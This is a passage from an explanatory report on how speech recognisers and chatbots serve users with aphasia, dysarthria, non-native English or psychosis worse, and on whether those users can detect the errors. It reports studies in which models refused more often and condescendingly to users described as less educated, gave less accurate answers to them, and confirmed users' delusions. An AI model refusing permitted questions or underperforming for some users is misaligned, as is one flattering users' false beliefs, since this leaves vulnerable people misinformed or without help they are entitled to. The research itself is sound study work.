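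Counting only insertions does not solve the problem, because a transcript that repeats a stuttered word too often also contains insertions. Mei and colleagues therefore used several automatic scores to pick out 1,198 suspicious transcripts, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 56, all from Whisper. Of these, 35 contained text in another language, 16 contained material such as video captions or website text, and only 2 continued the speaker's sentence in a plausible way. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56, a far more uneven split than in *Careless Whisper*. The search method may have exaggerated the difference, because it selected the transcripts that scored worst, and speakers with aphasia had more bad transcripts of every kind. It could also miss a short invention in an otherwise accurate transcript.

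A single transcript with a very long invented passage can dominate an average. Alsayegh and Masood got a 4,019-word transcript for an eight-word sentence, which is an error rate of about 50,000%. They capped the rate at 100% per utterance, as Zheng and colleagues did in the contest. The cap keeps one transcript from dominating the average, but it also gives a very long invention the same score as a short transcript in which every word is wrong.

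An alternative is the match error rate, which McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, used to compare services on the speech of English learners. It adds the inserted words to the denominator:

MER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

Here H is the number of words the recogniser got right, and the other letters mean the same as in word error rate. The result cannot exceed 100%, which makes averages easier to interpret. The lunch message from the opening section has 11 errors and 4 correct words, so its match error rate is 11/15, or 73%, compared with a word error rate of 183%. But match error rate still ranks the two transcripts of the doctor's appointment in the wrong order. The harmless one scores 4/9, or 44%, and the one with the invented symptom scores 4/13, or 31%.

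### Scores that take account of meaning

Some researchers try to measure how much of the meaning survives. In the contest run by Zheng and colleagues, one speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with an error rate of 20%, and another wrote "how to spell exercise", with an error rate of 40%. The organisers' meaning score reversed the ranking, giving the first transcript 42% and the second 90%. The score combines whether the transcript logically follows from the reference, how similar the two are in meaning, and how similar they sound. The researchers weighted these measures to match the judgements of six human readers.

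The choice of score often makes little difference when comparing whole systems. Across 29 systems in the contest, meaning score and word error rate had a correlation of −0.96. Alsayegh and Masood found a similar relationship for individual utterances of dysarthric speech, where transcripts with many wrong words had usually lost the meaning too. Of 1,857 transcripts with an error rate of at least 50%, only 23 scored 70% or more on BERTScore, a different measure of meaning.

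Automatic meaning scores are also sometimes wrong. Toyin and colleagues found that BERTScore gave 0.84 out of 1 to "your your bullet" as a transcript of "you're a bully".

Researchers working with deaf and hard-of-hearing people have gone further by estimating which errors matter most to readers. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, start from evidence that many deaf readers pick out the key words of a sentence and skip words they can predict. Their score, called ACE, first gives each error an impact:

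impact = 0.65 × U + 0.35 × D

U measures how hard the correct word is to predict from its neighbours, and D measures how far the error is from it in meaning. The researchers set the two weights using an earlier study in which 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people answered questions about texts with recognition errors. The score for a whole caption is then

ACE = (largest impact) / (log N − log n)

where N is the number of words spoken and n the number of errors. Higher scores are worse. In one example, two captions for the same sentence both have a word error rate of 25%. One turns "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains", and scores 0.65. The other only drops small words such as "on" and "to", and scores 0.28.

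Kafle and Huenerfauth tested ACE with another 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who rated 45 pairs of captions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE but only 0.11 with word error rate. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen captions with word error rates between 25% and 30%, and a measure that varies so little cannot predict much. The test shows that ACE can separate better captions from worse ones when their word error rates are similar, but it does not show that ACE would have such a large advantage on ordinary captions.

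ACE is also poorly suited to invented text. For an inserted word, the formula estimates D from the word's length, so it penalizes an invented "cancer" as much as an invented "window" in the same place. If there are more errors than spoken words, as in the lunch message, the denominator becomes negative and the score is meaningless.

Later work tried to better estimate which words matter. For *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (2018), Kafle and Huenerfauth had people rate the importance of each word in transcribed conversations, then trained a model to predict the ratings. *Using BERT Embeddings to Model Word Importance in Conversational Transcripts* (2022) reports that representing words in context brought the predictions closer to the human ratings. Someone with aphasia who reads only a few words at a time may also depend heavily on key words, but weights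 fitted to deaf readers may not suit them.

ACE measures how much damage an error does, but not how likely the reader is to notice it, which matters for oversight. The people who rated the captions could see the correct sentence above each pair, while someone relying on captions in a meeting sees only the caption. To that reader, a sentence without its small words is obviously faulty, but "relief worker" looks normal, even though it is the more damaging error.

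### What satisfied users can tell us

Users can help judge whether errors matter in practice. In the survey by Mei and colleagues mentioned in the opening section, five of the seven people with aphasia said speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, one said "very well" and one said "not well at all". Five of the seven used it often or frequently.

The researchers seem to have found the answers hard to interpret. An earlier version of the audit, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025), reported six participants and said recognisers worked "only" moderately well for five of them. The 2026 version calls it surprising that just one person answered "not well at all".

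Satisfaction is good evidence that a tool is useful, but much weaker evidence that its transcripts are accurate, because some errors go unnoticed. Someone who finds typing slow and tiring may reasonably accept a transcript with a high word error rate. The seven participants belonged to a university group that meets weekly to discuss topics such as research, therapy and technology, and they could complete an online survey, so people who had severe reading difficulties or had given up on speech recognition were probably less likely to take part.

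All seven participants said they were concerned when the researchers showed them examples of invented text from *Careless Whisper*. People can therefore be fairly happy with a speech recogniser and still worry about errors they might not have seen. It is unknown whether the participants' own transcripts contained such errors, because the audit measured error rates on archived recordings and the survey did not test whether participants could find mistakes in a transcript.

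## How language models serve atypical users worse

When someone dictates a question to a chatbot, the speech recogniser's errors are passed on to the language model. But a chatbot can serve atypical users badly even when it receives exactly what they meant to write. Sometimes its answer is worse because of who the user seems to be or how they write. Sometimes it gives an answer that would suit most people but is wrong for this user.

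### Telling the model who is asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) examined whether a model's accuracy depends on the person asking. The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. It asked each question both with no biography and after short biographies of the supposed user that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin.

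On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama all gave significantly fewer correct answers when the user's biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was largest for users who were both. The effect was weaker on SciQ, where the models scored higher overall. There, Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, Llama's drop was only marginally significant, and GPT-4's could have been chance. For highly educated users, country of origin made almost no difference to GPT-4 and Llama. Claude did worse for Iranian users, but better for Chinese users than with no biography.

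Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama, refused these users 0.03% and 1.83% of the time, both slightly below their rates with no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. In one reply, Claude declined because the question seemed to lie outside the user's experience of life in a small village. It also refused to answer some questions about subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

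Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but a wrong answer looks like any other, and they cannot know that someone with a different biography would have got the right one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that the misinformation reaches the people least able to identify it, but they did not measure whether anyone could identify it.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested stated identity rather than real users' writing. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but the researchers respond that chatbots with memory now store personal details and can use them in later conversations.

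Stating an identity and showing it through dialect can have opposite effects on whether a model refuses a request. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on completing 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals rose when the prompt stated that the user was a Black man. When the instruction was written in African American English or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, and the completions were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, though more negative in tone. Only one instruction sentence was in dialect, and the researchers drafted it with a language model's help. The study varied race and nationality, not education, so its result does not contradict the earlier one. But it makes it risky to use a model's response to a stated identity to predict how it will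 treat people who never state one.

Less educated users do not always get worse answers. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions of harmful drug reactions across 25 invented personas and found that a specialised medical model was more accurate for those with little education or unstable housing than for postgraduates.

These follow-ups change the method as well as the models, so they don't show whether current versions of GPT and Claude still behave as the 2024 versions did.

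### Changing how the question is written

Most users unintentionally reveal something about themselves in how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that clues to race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently changed models' answers on subjects including medicine, law and salaries. Other researchers use software to add errors or unusual grammar to a question, then check whether the model's answer gets worse.

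Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote test questions to imitate beginners in English with eight different first languages. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the original questions correctly, but only 73.7% when the rewriting imitated French speakers and 68.8% when it imitated Arabic speakers. Typos alone lowered accuracy much less, to 80.8% at the highest of three error rates. With both changes, accuracy for the Arabic version fell to 64.1%, a drop about equal to the sum of the two separate drops.

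Typos mattered more when the model had to follow precise instructions, perhaps because a typo can change what an instruction requires. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply meets the requirements in the prompt, ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 78% to 64% when prompts were in second-language English and to 53% when they had heavy typos.

The size of the MMLU drop warrants some caution, because Liu and colleagues chose the beginner level partly to make the effect as large as possible. Rewriting a specialist exam question in beginner's English may also remove distinctions needed to answer it. If so, part of the drop comes from worse questions, and a human expert would score lower on them too.

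*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions in three American dialects: Chicano, Appalachian and Southern English. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points on SciQ and by 4.8 to 16.9 on MMLU. These figures cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the loss.

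In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied which features of a user's writing affect the quality of a chatbot's replies. They took real requests that Chinese-speaking users had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate them into English at controlled levels of skill, with a target score from 1 to 4 for each of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then sent 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models and had another model grade the replies on a five-point scale. They gave the grader a good translation of the original request so that it could judge whether the reply met the user's need.

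One extra point of skill on a dimension raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, compared with about 0.21 for making a model ten times larger. The models copied weak organisation and limited vocabulary into their replies, but not spelling mistakes. Someone who asks for help with a letter because they write poorly may therefore get one that is correctly spelled but still not very good. A user with poor English may also be less likely to notice, although the study did not test this.

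Content and mechanics had the largest effects. Poor content means that a prompt is vague or leaves out detail, so the reply is worse partly because the model has less information. Grammar mattered little. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies. The grades are imprecise, correlating at only 0.55 with those of human readers.

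### Medical questions

Writing style also affects the medical advice language models give. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typos, extra white space or colourful language to patients' messages. The models became more likely to recommend self-care, according to HealthDay's *Typos slang trip up AI medical assessments* (2025). Lead author Abinitha Gourabathina says failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one, in Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*.

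In a larger follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models to judge from patient descriptions whether each patient should manage at home, see someone in person, or have a test or referral. They took the majority view of three physicians on the original descriptions as the correct answer. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the descriptions to sound more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious, and also to change or remove the patient's gender.

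On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 15.91. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.62 points. The most accurate model on tidy text may therefore not be the best one for a patient who writes untidily.

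Because a rewrite may accidentally change the medical facts, the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after. On these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2, averaged over all the rewrites, including those for gender. The physicians gained 0.8, but the comparison favors them because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians were stable. The models' losses are still informative, though GPT-4o's is modest. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise reports that models change their treatment advice with a patient's gender and style of language more than clinicians do.

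The two studies by Gourabathina's teams found errors in opposite directions. In the first, altered messages led to more advice to stay at home, while in the second they led to more unnecessary care. Both results may be right for the models and rewrites involved, but the difference means a patient or clinic can't correct for the problem simply by treating the advice as too cautious or not cautious enough.

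None of these studies uses writing by people with language disorders such as aphasia or developmental language disorder. In every experiment that altered the wording, software did much or all of the rewriting, and the changes resemble second-language grammar, typing errors or nervousness. A word substitution typical of aphasia, such as "table" for "bed", contains no misspelling for a model to correct. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that missing or wrong content would matter more than broken grammar, but they come from imitation second-language writing and may not apply to language disorders. The newest commercial model in the writing-style tests is ChatGPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the size of the effect on today's best models is also uncertain.

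### The atypicality argument

A model can also fail atypical users by treating them exactly like everyone else. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that this danger follows from how language models work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces likely text. A reply is "model-typical" if it is representative of what the model would produce in response to that message.
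2. What a reply means to a user depends on how the user interprets it. An interpretation is typical of a population if most people in that population would share it.
3. For most users the two go together. The model responds as if a typical person had written the message, and a typical person understands the reply in the usual way.
4. Some people's interpretations differ systematically from the norm, for example because of psychosis, intoxication or intellectual disability.
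5. A model-typical reply can therefore be inappropriate for them, even though it would be appropriate for most people.

The paper's main example is a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" A language model will probably treat the danger as real and suggest contacting the police or going into hiding. This is sensible advice for someone a cartel is really pursuing, but it reinforces the patient's delusion, which may damage his relationships, interfere with his treatment and put him at risk.

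Garcia and colleagues' other example is the sentence "Do everyone a favour, please", which most people would read as a mild request. A paranoid patient might read it as a threat, or as an instruction to kill himself. Here the patient misreads the reply, whereas in the cartel case he understands it as anyone would, and the mistake is that the model responded as if his message were true. A model that detected the delusion could avoid advising him to hide, but detecting it would not be enough to predict which harmless sentences he will find threatening.

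This sort of misreading also happens outside psychiatry. Someone with aphasia who picks out a few familiar words from "Do not stop taking the tablets" might read it as "stop taking the tablets".

According to Garcia and colleagues, making the model more truthful would not be enough. Suppose a patient writes that aliens have chosen him for a mission, and the model identifies this as a delusion. Its reply could still acknowledge his feelings, gently question the belief or change the subject. Clinicians use all three approaches, and the right one depends on how distressed the patient is and how much he trusts the person talking to him. They generally avoid playing along, because it can strengthen the belief.

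### Could a better-informed model adapt?

Garcia and colleagues accept that teaching a model how psychiatric patients interpret things would help with common, well-studied patterns, but they expect it to fail for patients whose symptoms or circumstances are unusual even among patients. Major depression alone can involve up to 227 combinations of symptoms. Some patients do not recognise their own symptoms and so cannot report them.

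In one hypothetical case, a woman with severe anxiety and occasional paranoia is running out of medication when a snowstorm closes the only shop nearby. Her partner, who normally calms her down, is stranded at work. A model trained on similar patients might suggest calling the partner, which could make her feel more isolated. It could ask questions first, but someone in a crisis may be unable to answer them. Constantly monitoring her phone and location would give the model more context, but it would reduce her privacy and might make her condition worse.

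This example is less convincing than the cartel one. A human adviser on a telephone helpline would also lack most of the relevant facts, so the difficulty comes from missing information rather than anything specific to language models. The paper notes that the person in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either. It concludes that developers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. That is probably true, but it does not establish how often the harmful replies occur.

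The third premise is also open to challenge, because a model could choose the reply that does the least harm on average across the people who might have sent the message, rather than write for the most likely reader. The following invented numbers illustrate this for the cartel message.

| Reply | Harm if the cartel is real | Harm if it is a delusion | Average harm if 20% of senders are deluded | Average harm if 80% are |
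|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise hiding from the cartel | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Treat the message as a symptom | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Acknowledge the fear without confirming its cause, and suggest contacting someone trusted | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

If 80% of senders are deluded, as might be the case in an app for psychiatric patients, the cautious third reply is best because, though imperfect for everyone, it is very bad for nobody. If only 20% are deluded, advising people to hide does the least harm on average, even though it gives one sender in five a harmful answer. On these numbers, the cautious reply is better once more than 5/13 of senders, or about 38%, are deluded. The objection has some force, because a sensible policy can do better than giving the likely reply. But without more information about the sender, any policy still trades one group's interests against another's.

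### How models reply to delusional messages

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote two test messages for each of five psychiatric symptoms, including delusions. They gave the models a summary of clinical guidelines and, in some tests, part of a real therapy transcript. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405b answered the delusional messages appropriately about 45% of the time. Across all five symptoms, the models answered appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for sixteen human therapists.

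One of the two delusional messages came from someone who believed they were dead and wondered why people were treating them normally. None of the language models told the person they were alive. Noni, a commercial therapy chatbot, referred to the difficult feelings that can follow "after passing away". Because there were only two messages per symptom, one message that every model answers badly has a large effect on the score.

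The test also assumes that the model should correct the delusion. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, assumed the opposite. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they drew up seven criteria for judging replies to people with psychosis, then applied them to four models' answers to 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions. Under these criteria, both validating and challenging the delusion count against a reply. Telling someone who believes they are dead that they are alive could therefore pass Moore and colleagues' test and fail this one. The disagreement supports Garcia and colleagues' point that no one can judge whether a reply is appropriate without knowing about the patient.

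There is wider agreement that a reply shouldn't confirm a delusion. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) measured how often models confirm one. Drawing on 40 reported cases, they created 30 fictional users and had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations. Each user had two equally distressed versions, one with a delusion and one without, to separate the effect of the delusion from the effect of the distress.

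GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the fictional user's delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. When asked, every model recognised the user's distress about equally often with and without the delusion, so the smaller models' failures were not due to missing it. But when the user talked of self-harm or harming others, OLMo-3-7B pointed towards help in 37.2% of turns without a delusion and only 8.3% with one.

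The researchers also tested a version of the better-informed model on the four open systems. Prompting a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not make it confirm fewer delusions. Prompting it to check for a delusion and then plan a suitable response helped, but the models were unreliable at detecting delusions. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that contained none.

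A model prone to false alarms like these will sometimes treat a real danger as a symptom. None of these studies includes a user whose frightening claim is true, so they don't measure how often this happens. Aquilina and colleagues also left out delusions of persecution, the kind in the cartel example. Their fictional users believed they had a spiritual mission, believed an AI was conscious, or depended on an AI emotionally.

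Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, looked at timing. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who is stressed, isolated and sleeping badly, and gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated every reply. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | First day it advised a break from the chatbot | Days with that advice |
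|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | never | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | never | never | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded earliest, on day 3, but Sterna and colleagues regard this as premature because the user had reported only mild oddities by then. The model also offered little emotional support afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 combined support with advice to step away. Both GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem and were supportive, but kept presenting themselves as the user's helper. Each model had only one conversation, and the script did not change in response to the replies, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

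These studies are evidence against the strongest version of the atypicality argument. GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B fail delusional users at different rates, but their rates should be similar if poor replies followed directly from predicting likely text. Training evidently makes a large difference for patterns that developers know about. The studies provide much less evidence about patients with rare symptoms or unusual circumstances, for whom Garcia and colleagues expect the worst results.

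### Why the user may welcome the harmful reply

Garcia and colleagues note that a patient may not find a harmful reply inappropriate. The man who fears a cartel gets practical advice that treats his fear as justified, perhaps after his family and doctors have told him he is mistaken. Checking the reply against his own beliefs would not reveal the problem, because the two agree.

A faulty reply may also sound kind. In Aquilina and colleagues' study of delusional conversations, between 73% and 81% of the open models' emotionally validating turns also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. In Sterna and colleagues' study, the four models that never recognised the problem became more supportive as the user got worse, so the user would see growing sympathy and no sign of a mistake.

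He may therefore detect almost none of these faulty replies, though for a different reason than someone with aphasia. He can read every word, so larger print or a spoken version would not help. He has no reason to complain and might even rate the answer highly. If developers used that rating for preference training, they would be rewarding the error. A relative or doctor could spot the problem, but only if he shows them the conversation.

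This account is plausible, but researchers have not tested it on real patients. All four studies of delusional messages used scripted or simulated users, so none measured how often a patient accepts a harmful reply. Some patients doubt their delusions and ask for help telling them from reality, and these patients may well notice when a chatbot agrees too readily.

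## How people notice errors in language, and what aphasia changes

Whether a user catches a machine's mistake depends partly on how people notice errors in language. Psychologists have mostly studied this in speakers who catch their own slips, such as someone who says "dog", stops, and says "cat". According to one of the two main theories of how speakers do this, speaking itself produces a warning signal, which users don't get from text that a machine wrote.

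### Listening to oneself

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed in the 1980s that speakers monitor their own speech with the same comprehension system they use for other people's, and notice an error when what they hear isn't what they meant. The theory has two loops. In the external loop, speakers hear the words they have said aloud. In the internal loop, a planned word reaches the comprehension system before they pronounce it, so they can stop some errors before anyone hears them.

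*Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) reviews evidence that people check their speech internally. Speakers sometimes break off as little as 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error, too soon to have heard it and reacted. They also catch errors when loud noise masks their voice. In an experiment that induced people to swap the first sounds of two words, participants made fewer swaps when the result would have been obscene, but had a stronger skin response, as if they had noticed the obscene phrase and suppressed it.

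Roelofs adds a comparison step to Levelt's theory. A speaker who means a cat but says "dog" recognises the word "dog", compares it with the concept they set out to name, and finds that the two don't match. Detecting an error therefore requires comprehension, but the speaker also has to remember the intended meaning and make the comparison, and brain damage can affect either ability separately.

### A warning from the production system

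Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed a different mechanism in 2011. When someone sees a picture of a cat, its features (feline, meows, is an animal) activate the word "cat" and partly activate "dog", which shares some of them. The person says the most active word. The monitor measures the gap in activation between the two most active words, and a small gap means high conflict.

If "cat" reaches an activation of 0.9 and "dog" reaches 0.3 (invented numbers), the gap is 0.6 and the speaker has almost certainly picked the right word. If the values are 0.50 and 0.48, the gap is only 0.02 and the speaker could easily have picked the wrong one. A smaller gap means more conflict, and once conflict passes a threshold, the monitor treats the response as an error. The model then repeats the calculation for the sounds of the word. None of this requires the speaker to understand what they have said, although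 according to the theory people also listen to themselves after speaking.

Brain damage can make this signal useless. If the connections from meanings to words are weak, the leading candidates end up close together even when the speaker picks the right one, so high conflict no longer indicates an error. This predicts that people with weak connections between meanings and words should miss their wrong words, while those with weak connections between words and sounds should miss their mispronunciations.

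Supporters of the conflict theory also argue that hearing inner and spoken words almost at once would be like a constant echo. Roelofs replies that the internal loop carries an abstract plan of the word without its phonetic detail, and that the mind can keep the two streams apart. In one experiment, people could search a word in their heads for a particular sound while counting aloud.

### What patients with aphasia show

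Aphasia offers a way to test the theories. If speakers catch their errors by listening to themselves, people with poor comprehension should catch fewer. If the error signal comes from production, detection should depend on how well a person produces words. *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, 2011) found that error detection correlated strongly with production skills but not significantly with comprehension. The sample was 29 patients naming pictures, according to *Role of the lateral prefrontal cortex in speech monitoring*.

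Individual cases also suggest this. One woman with severe auditory agnosia, an inability to make sense of sounds, could not recognise a cow mooing or someone typing, yet she noticed many of her own speech errors. Another patient understood speech well but was poor at noticing errors.

Roelofs does not think such cases refute the listening theory. The woman may have had a working internal loop, and the other patient may have had trouble with the comparison step. Some evidence also supports the theory. People with Wernicke's aphasia, who have poor comprehension, are less aware of their language problems than people with Broca's aphasia, and a study of 48 patients found a correlation between comprehension and self-monitoring. Roelofs also points out that a patient who says "dog ... no" has already said "dog" aloud, and may have caught the error by hearing it.

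*Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (Mandal, Fama and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful data for judging between the theories. Its analysis covered 64 people with aphasia after a stroke, each of whom made at least ten errors when naming pictures. On average, the participants flagged only 40% of their errors, even though they scored 93% on spoken yes/no questions and 92% on matching spoken words to pictures.

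Different abilities predicted how well people detected different kinds of error. For errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", the only predictor left in the final analysis was word-to-picture matching, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation. For errors of sound, the predictors were speaking in longer utterances and doing well on tests of executive control, the ability to manage and manipulate information. The first result fits the listening theory, and the second a production-based one. Together they support Nozari's (2020) argument, in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, that no single mechanism could do all the monitoring that communication requires.

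The 40% figure is only a rough measure of what people noticed. Mandal and colleagues did not ask participants to point out errors, and they counted only spoken comments and new attempts at the word, so a head shake did not count. Overcounting is also possible. Nozari warns in *Criteria for error detection and repair in aphasia* that a patient may reject a word because the tester gave no sign of approval.

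Mandal and colleagues also measured something close to the covariance in the opening section, but for people's own errors instead of a machine's. Naming accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the share of errors caught (r = 0.03), so people who made more errors were no worse at catching them. But people who spoke in longer utterances caught more (r = 0.51). Speech recognisers do worst on non-fluent speakers, and if these speakers also miss the most errors, the claim in this report's title would hold for them. The scoring makes this uncertain, because someone who finds speaking very hard may notice an error and say nothing about it.

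### Checking text that a machine wrote

None of these experiments used machine-generated text, so applying the theories to it is an inference. When a phone generates a sentence, no rival words compete in the user's mind to produce it, so there is no conflict to detect. The internal loop doesn't help either, because the user never planned the sentence. The user has to understand it as they would someone else's, remember what they said or meant, and compare the two.

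Roelofs's account supports part of this inference. When people speak, the production system directly activates the matching words and sounds in the comprehension system, whereas listeners have to work these out from the signal. Roelofs concludes that damage to comprehension may therefore harm self-monitoring less than it harms understanding others. If so, people could be good at catching their own slips but poor at checking a transcript, even under the listening theory.

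The woman with auditory agnosia shows how much the form of the output could matter. Mandal and colleagues note that she could still read, so she could probably have checked a message on a screen but not one that a synthetic voice read to her. A voice would be better for the 46-year-old man in the opening section, who understands speech but reads only a few words.

Detection also depends on the type of error. Recognisers usually write real words, so most of their errors resemble the errors of meaning in Mandal and colleagues' study. Word comprehension was the best predictor of whether people detected those errors. The woman with auditory agnosia caught almost all her errors of sound but ignored her errors of meaning. Her skill at catching mispronunciations would be of little help in spotting a fluent sentence with the wrong content.

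Checking text on a screen is easier in some ways than monitoring speech. The text stays in place, the user can reread it without having to plan the next word at the same time, and the software can ask for confirmation. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of d for transcripts, which could be higher or lower.

A transcript can also help people catch their own mistakes. One woman told Mao and colleagues that she had wanted to meet on Wednesday but had said Monday. A perfect recogniser would write "Monday", and seeing it on the screen would give her a second chance to notice the slip if she had missed it while speaking.

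### Who gets many errors and checks poorly

The table lists recognition error rates from the earlier sections alongside what clinicians generally find about comprehension and awareness. The last column is inferred from the other two. The error rates for aphasia come from one audit and can be compared with each other, but not with those for dysarthria and stuttering.

| Condition | Word error rate | Understanding of language and awareness of errors | Do both halves of the claim hold? |
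|---|---|---|---|
| Global aphasia | 30.5% | Severely impaired understanding | Yes |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 17.8% | Impaired understanding, often reduced awareness | Yes |
| Broca's aphasia | 21.5% | Fairly good understanding of conversation, good awareness | Partly |
| Conduction aphasia | 15.9% | Largely spared understanding, good awareness | Probably not |
| Dysarthria alone | 4% to 48%, depending on severity | Usually intact | No |
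| Stuttering | 14% to 25%, depending on system and scoring | Usually intact | No |

Global and Wernicke's aphasia fit the claim best, because poor comprehension makes a transcript with many errors hard to check.

Reduced awareness of errors is especially striking in jargon aphasia, in which much of a person's speech consists of made-up or unrelated words. The speaker may carry on as though everything made sense. Someone who doesn't realise they have said a non-word has no reason to suspect that a speech recogniser had trouble with it. But noticing one's own errors and judging a machine's are different abilities, so a patient with good comprehension and poor self-monitoring might notice errors more easily in a sentence on a screen than in their own speech.

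Broca's aphasia is harder to classify. People with it usually follow conversations and know when they have said something wrong. But Roelofs reports that they seem to rely on the internal loop alone to monitor their speech, and that their silent repairs make it more halting. If that is right, their awareness of their own errors may not extend to errors in machine text, which the internal loop cannot check. Many also struggle when the meaning depends on word order or small grammatical words. Reading "The nurse was called by my wife", they may pick out "nurse", "called" and "wife" and conclude that the nurse made the call.

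People with conduction aphasia often make errors in the sounds of words, which they typically notice and try several times to correct. Speech recognition systems make about twice as many errors on their speech as on that of speakers without aphasia, but people with conduction aphasia who read well can probably spot most of these errors.

Dysarthria and stuttering, which are not in themselves language disorders, are the clearest exceptions to the title's claim. A person who stutters on "I had therapy" and then reads "I had the tape" should notice the error at once. That is a safe assumption for many people, but the studies that measured these error rates used archived recordings and did not have the speakers check transcripts. Dysarthria can also occur with other problems, such as aphasia after a stroke, or trouble with memory, attention or learning in Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy.

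A person's type of aphasia is only a rough guide to their abilities. *Speaking and its disorders in adults* advises looking at each person's strengths and weaknesses. The table largely leaves out reading. Of the eleven people in Mao and colleagues' study, only one rated their understanding of speech below the level of complete sentences, but four rated their reading below that level. A person who can follow a conversation may therefore be unable to check a written message.

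Mao and colleagues did not test reading, and Mandal and colleagues tested comprehension only of spoken language. A reading test would be a better predictor of whether someone can check a transcript than a self-rating or a listening test, especially if it included sentences whose meaning depends on "not" or on word order.

How well a person talks is a poor substitute for a comprehension test. *How object naming dissociates from repetition and comprehension impairments* (2026) reports that testing only object naming missed about 37% of patients who had trouble with repetition or comprehension. Comprehension problems are less obvious in conversation than word-finding problems and may not show until someone tests for them. Relatives and app developers could therefore easily overestimate how well a fluent speaker can check what an app has written.

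### Completing a message from fragments

A communication aid that turns a few words into candidate sentences, like the prototype in the opening section, could help people who know what they want to say but can't build the sentence. It also makes the user's choice the main protection against a wrong message.

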